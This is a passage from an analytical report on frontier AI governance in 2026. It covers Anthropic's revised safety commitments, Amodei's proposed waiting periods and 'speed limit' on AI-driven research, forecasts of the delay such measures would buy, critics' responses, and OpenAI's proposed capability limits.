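Anthropic's own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing a risk report every three to six months, and publishing a roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. They include security against theft by states and, at certain capability levels, a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

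Anthropic also replaced two thresholds for automated research with one. The lower old threshold applied to a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic committed only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap if a model reached that threshold.

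Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it could not meet its requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the third, since honesty about constraints seemed better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and that no other frontier developer explained in such a structured way why it was proceeding.

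They also had reservations. A pause would have been a believable signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying carrying on won't have the same effect. Other companies might cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing more in return. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it did.

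Other critics were much harsher. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, The Next Web reported. Some people argue that the original promise was firmer than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund were less troubled by its loss, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

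One change to Anthropic's policy seems especially important for shared restraint. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with lower requirements and adopts stricter measures only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Both rules depend on what rivals do, but they can lead to opposite results. If two companies each intend to match the other and both start strict, neither has reason to relax until the other does, but if both start loose, each can wait indefinitely for the other to tighten. Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard at a comparable cost, but this helps only after a competitor has adopted one.

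### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In the second half of 2026 the discussion moved from what models can do to how quickly developers improve them. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually signed by 1,386 people, says that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September Amodei argued that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

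Amodei's November essay proposes a more specific plan, though he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the suggested length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

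Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A small calculation shows why the comparison is apt. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new one would have let them work faster, a wait of w days delays them by about

w × (1 − old speed/new speed).

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays the company by 10 days and a 14-day wait by about two. If it doubles the speed, the delays are 30 days and seven days. The wait therefore slows the company more when each model contributes more to the next, which is when people have most reason to want a slowdown.

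Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment for every model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is far shorter than Amodei recommended and links the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thought the proposal was closer to slowing to 85, and that the driver should stop.

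Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei did not say that a model had reached a threshold. The company had separately paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one.

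### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up AI research. The group's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they differ a good deal between measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
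| 60-to-90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap of 15 per cent on compute for capabilities research | About a year until AI research accelerates explosively |

The six-week delay gains only two to three days in the model because Anthropic continued its other research. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time, which was the main purpose of the delay. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during those six weeks, according to The Straits Times.

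Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that delays alone may give up much of its lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. This is the usual argument for delaying together.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since research would continue with an older AI model that is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for its estimates. They also compared their result with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that pacing might add a year or two; on their figures, a 60-day wait would add about a third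 of a year.

The estimates for waiting periods may also be generous. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of slightly better models and argue that none was significantly better than the one before.

The compute cap comes from Dean and Larsen, who illustrate it with a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. Under the cap, the company would have to move most of that compute to serving customers and safety work. They expect even the resulting year to be too short on its own, and would use it to set up something more durable.

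### Which proposals still need a capability threshold

| Proposal | Does it rest on a capability threshold? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Yes |
| Government power to block models (Amodei) | Partly; the test is unacceptable risk |
| Waiting period of 14 or 60 to 90 days | Only on whether a model is much stronger than earlier ones |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | No |
| Cap on compute for research (Dean and Larsen) | No |
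| Ban on using models less than six months old for AI research (Westover) | No |

A waiting period requires comparing two models, which is easier than judging whether either is dangerous, and nobody has to agree on a threat model first. But the wait ends on schedule even if the new model turns out to be alarming, unless someone has the power to extend it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against stopping only when a particular model looks too dangerous to use. Westover thinks this would be a mistake even if a company could tell exactly which uses of a model would cause harm, because a thief might steal the company's methods before it had built anything dangerous, and because a company that waits until the last moment may find it harder to stop than it expected. Promises to stop later are also hard for others to believe, whereas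 a company that makes a real sacrifice now shows that it is serious and leaves more time to negotiate.

That is a strong objection to using thresholds as the only trigger. It is weaker against thresholds with a wide buffer, though growth rates suggest that developers would have had to set such a buffer some time ago. Westover would prefer rules that start immediately, such as banning AI research with models less than six months old, or with any model made after January 2026. Inspectors could easily check compliance if they can see which models researchers use, but a government that doubts the danger has no more reason to accept these rules than it had to accept the six-month pause of 2023.

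Amodei's plan gives dangerous capabilities a larger role. He wants governments to be able to block commercial releases, internal training or internal use that would pose an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that the process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he supports giving governments this power because he trusts the companies' judgement even less. He also thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an early pause followed by negotiations with China.

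Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it covers. The criticism has some merit, because mandatory audits and tests would be harder for a small company reaching the frontier to manage than for Anthropic. But the waiting period would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm, which a company seeking protection would have little obvious reason to request. Westover worries about a different kind of capture, in which companies continue dangerous practices with an auditor's approval.

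OpenAI's proposal is the closest to the original idea of 2023. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits, measure progress partly by perplexity, and pass each threshold only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin reports that the first limit would be based on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it would depend on the state of safeguards as well as the model's capability. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.
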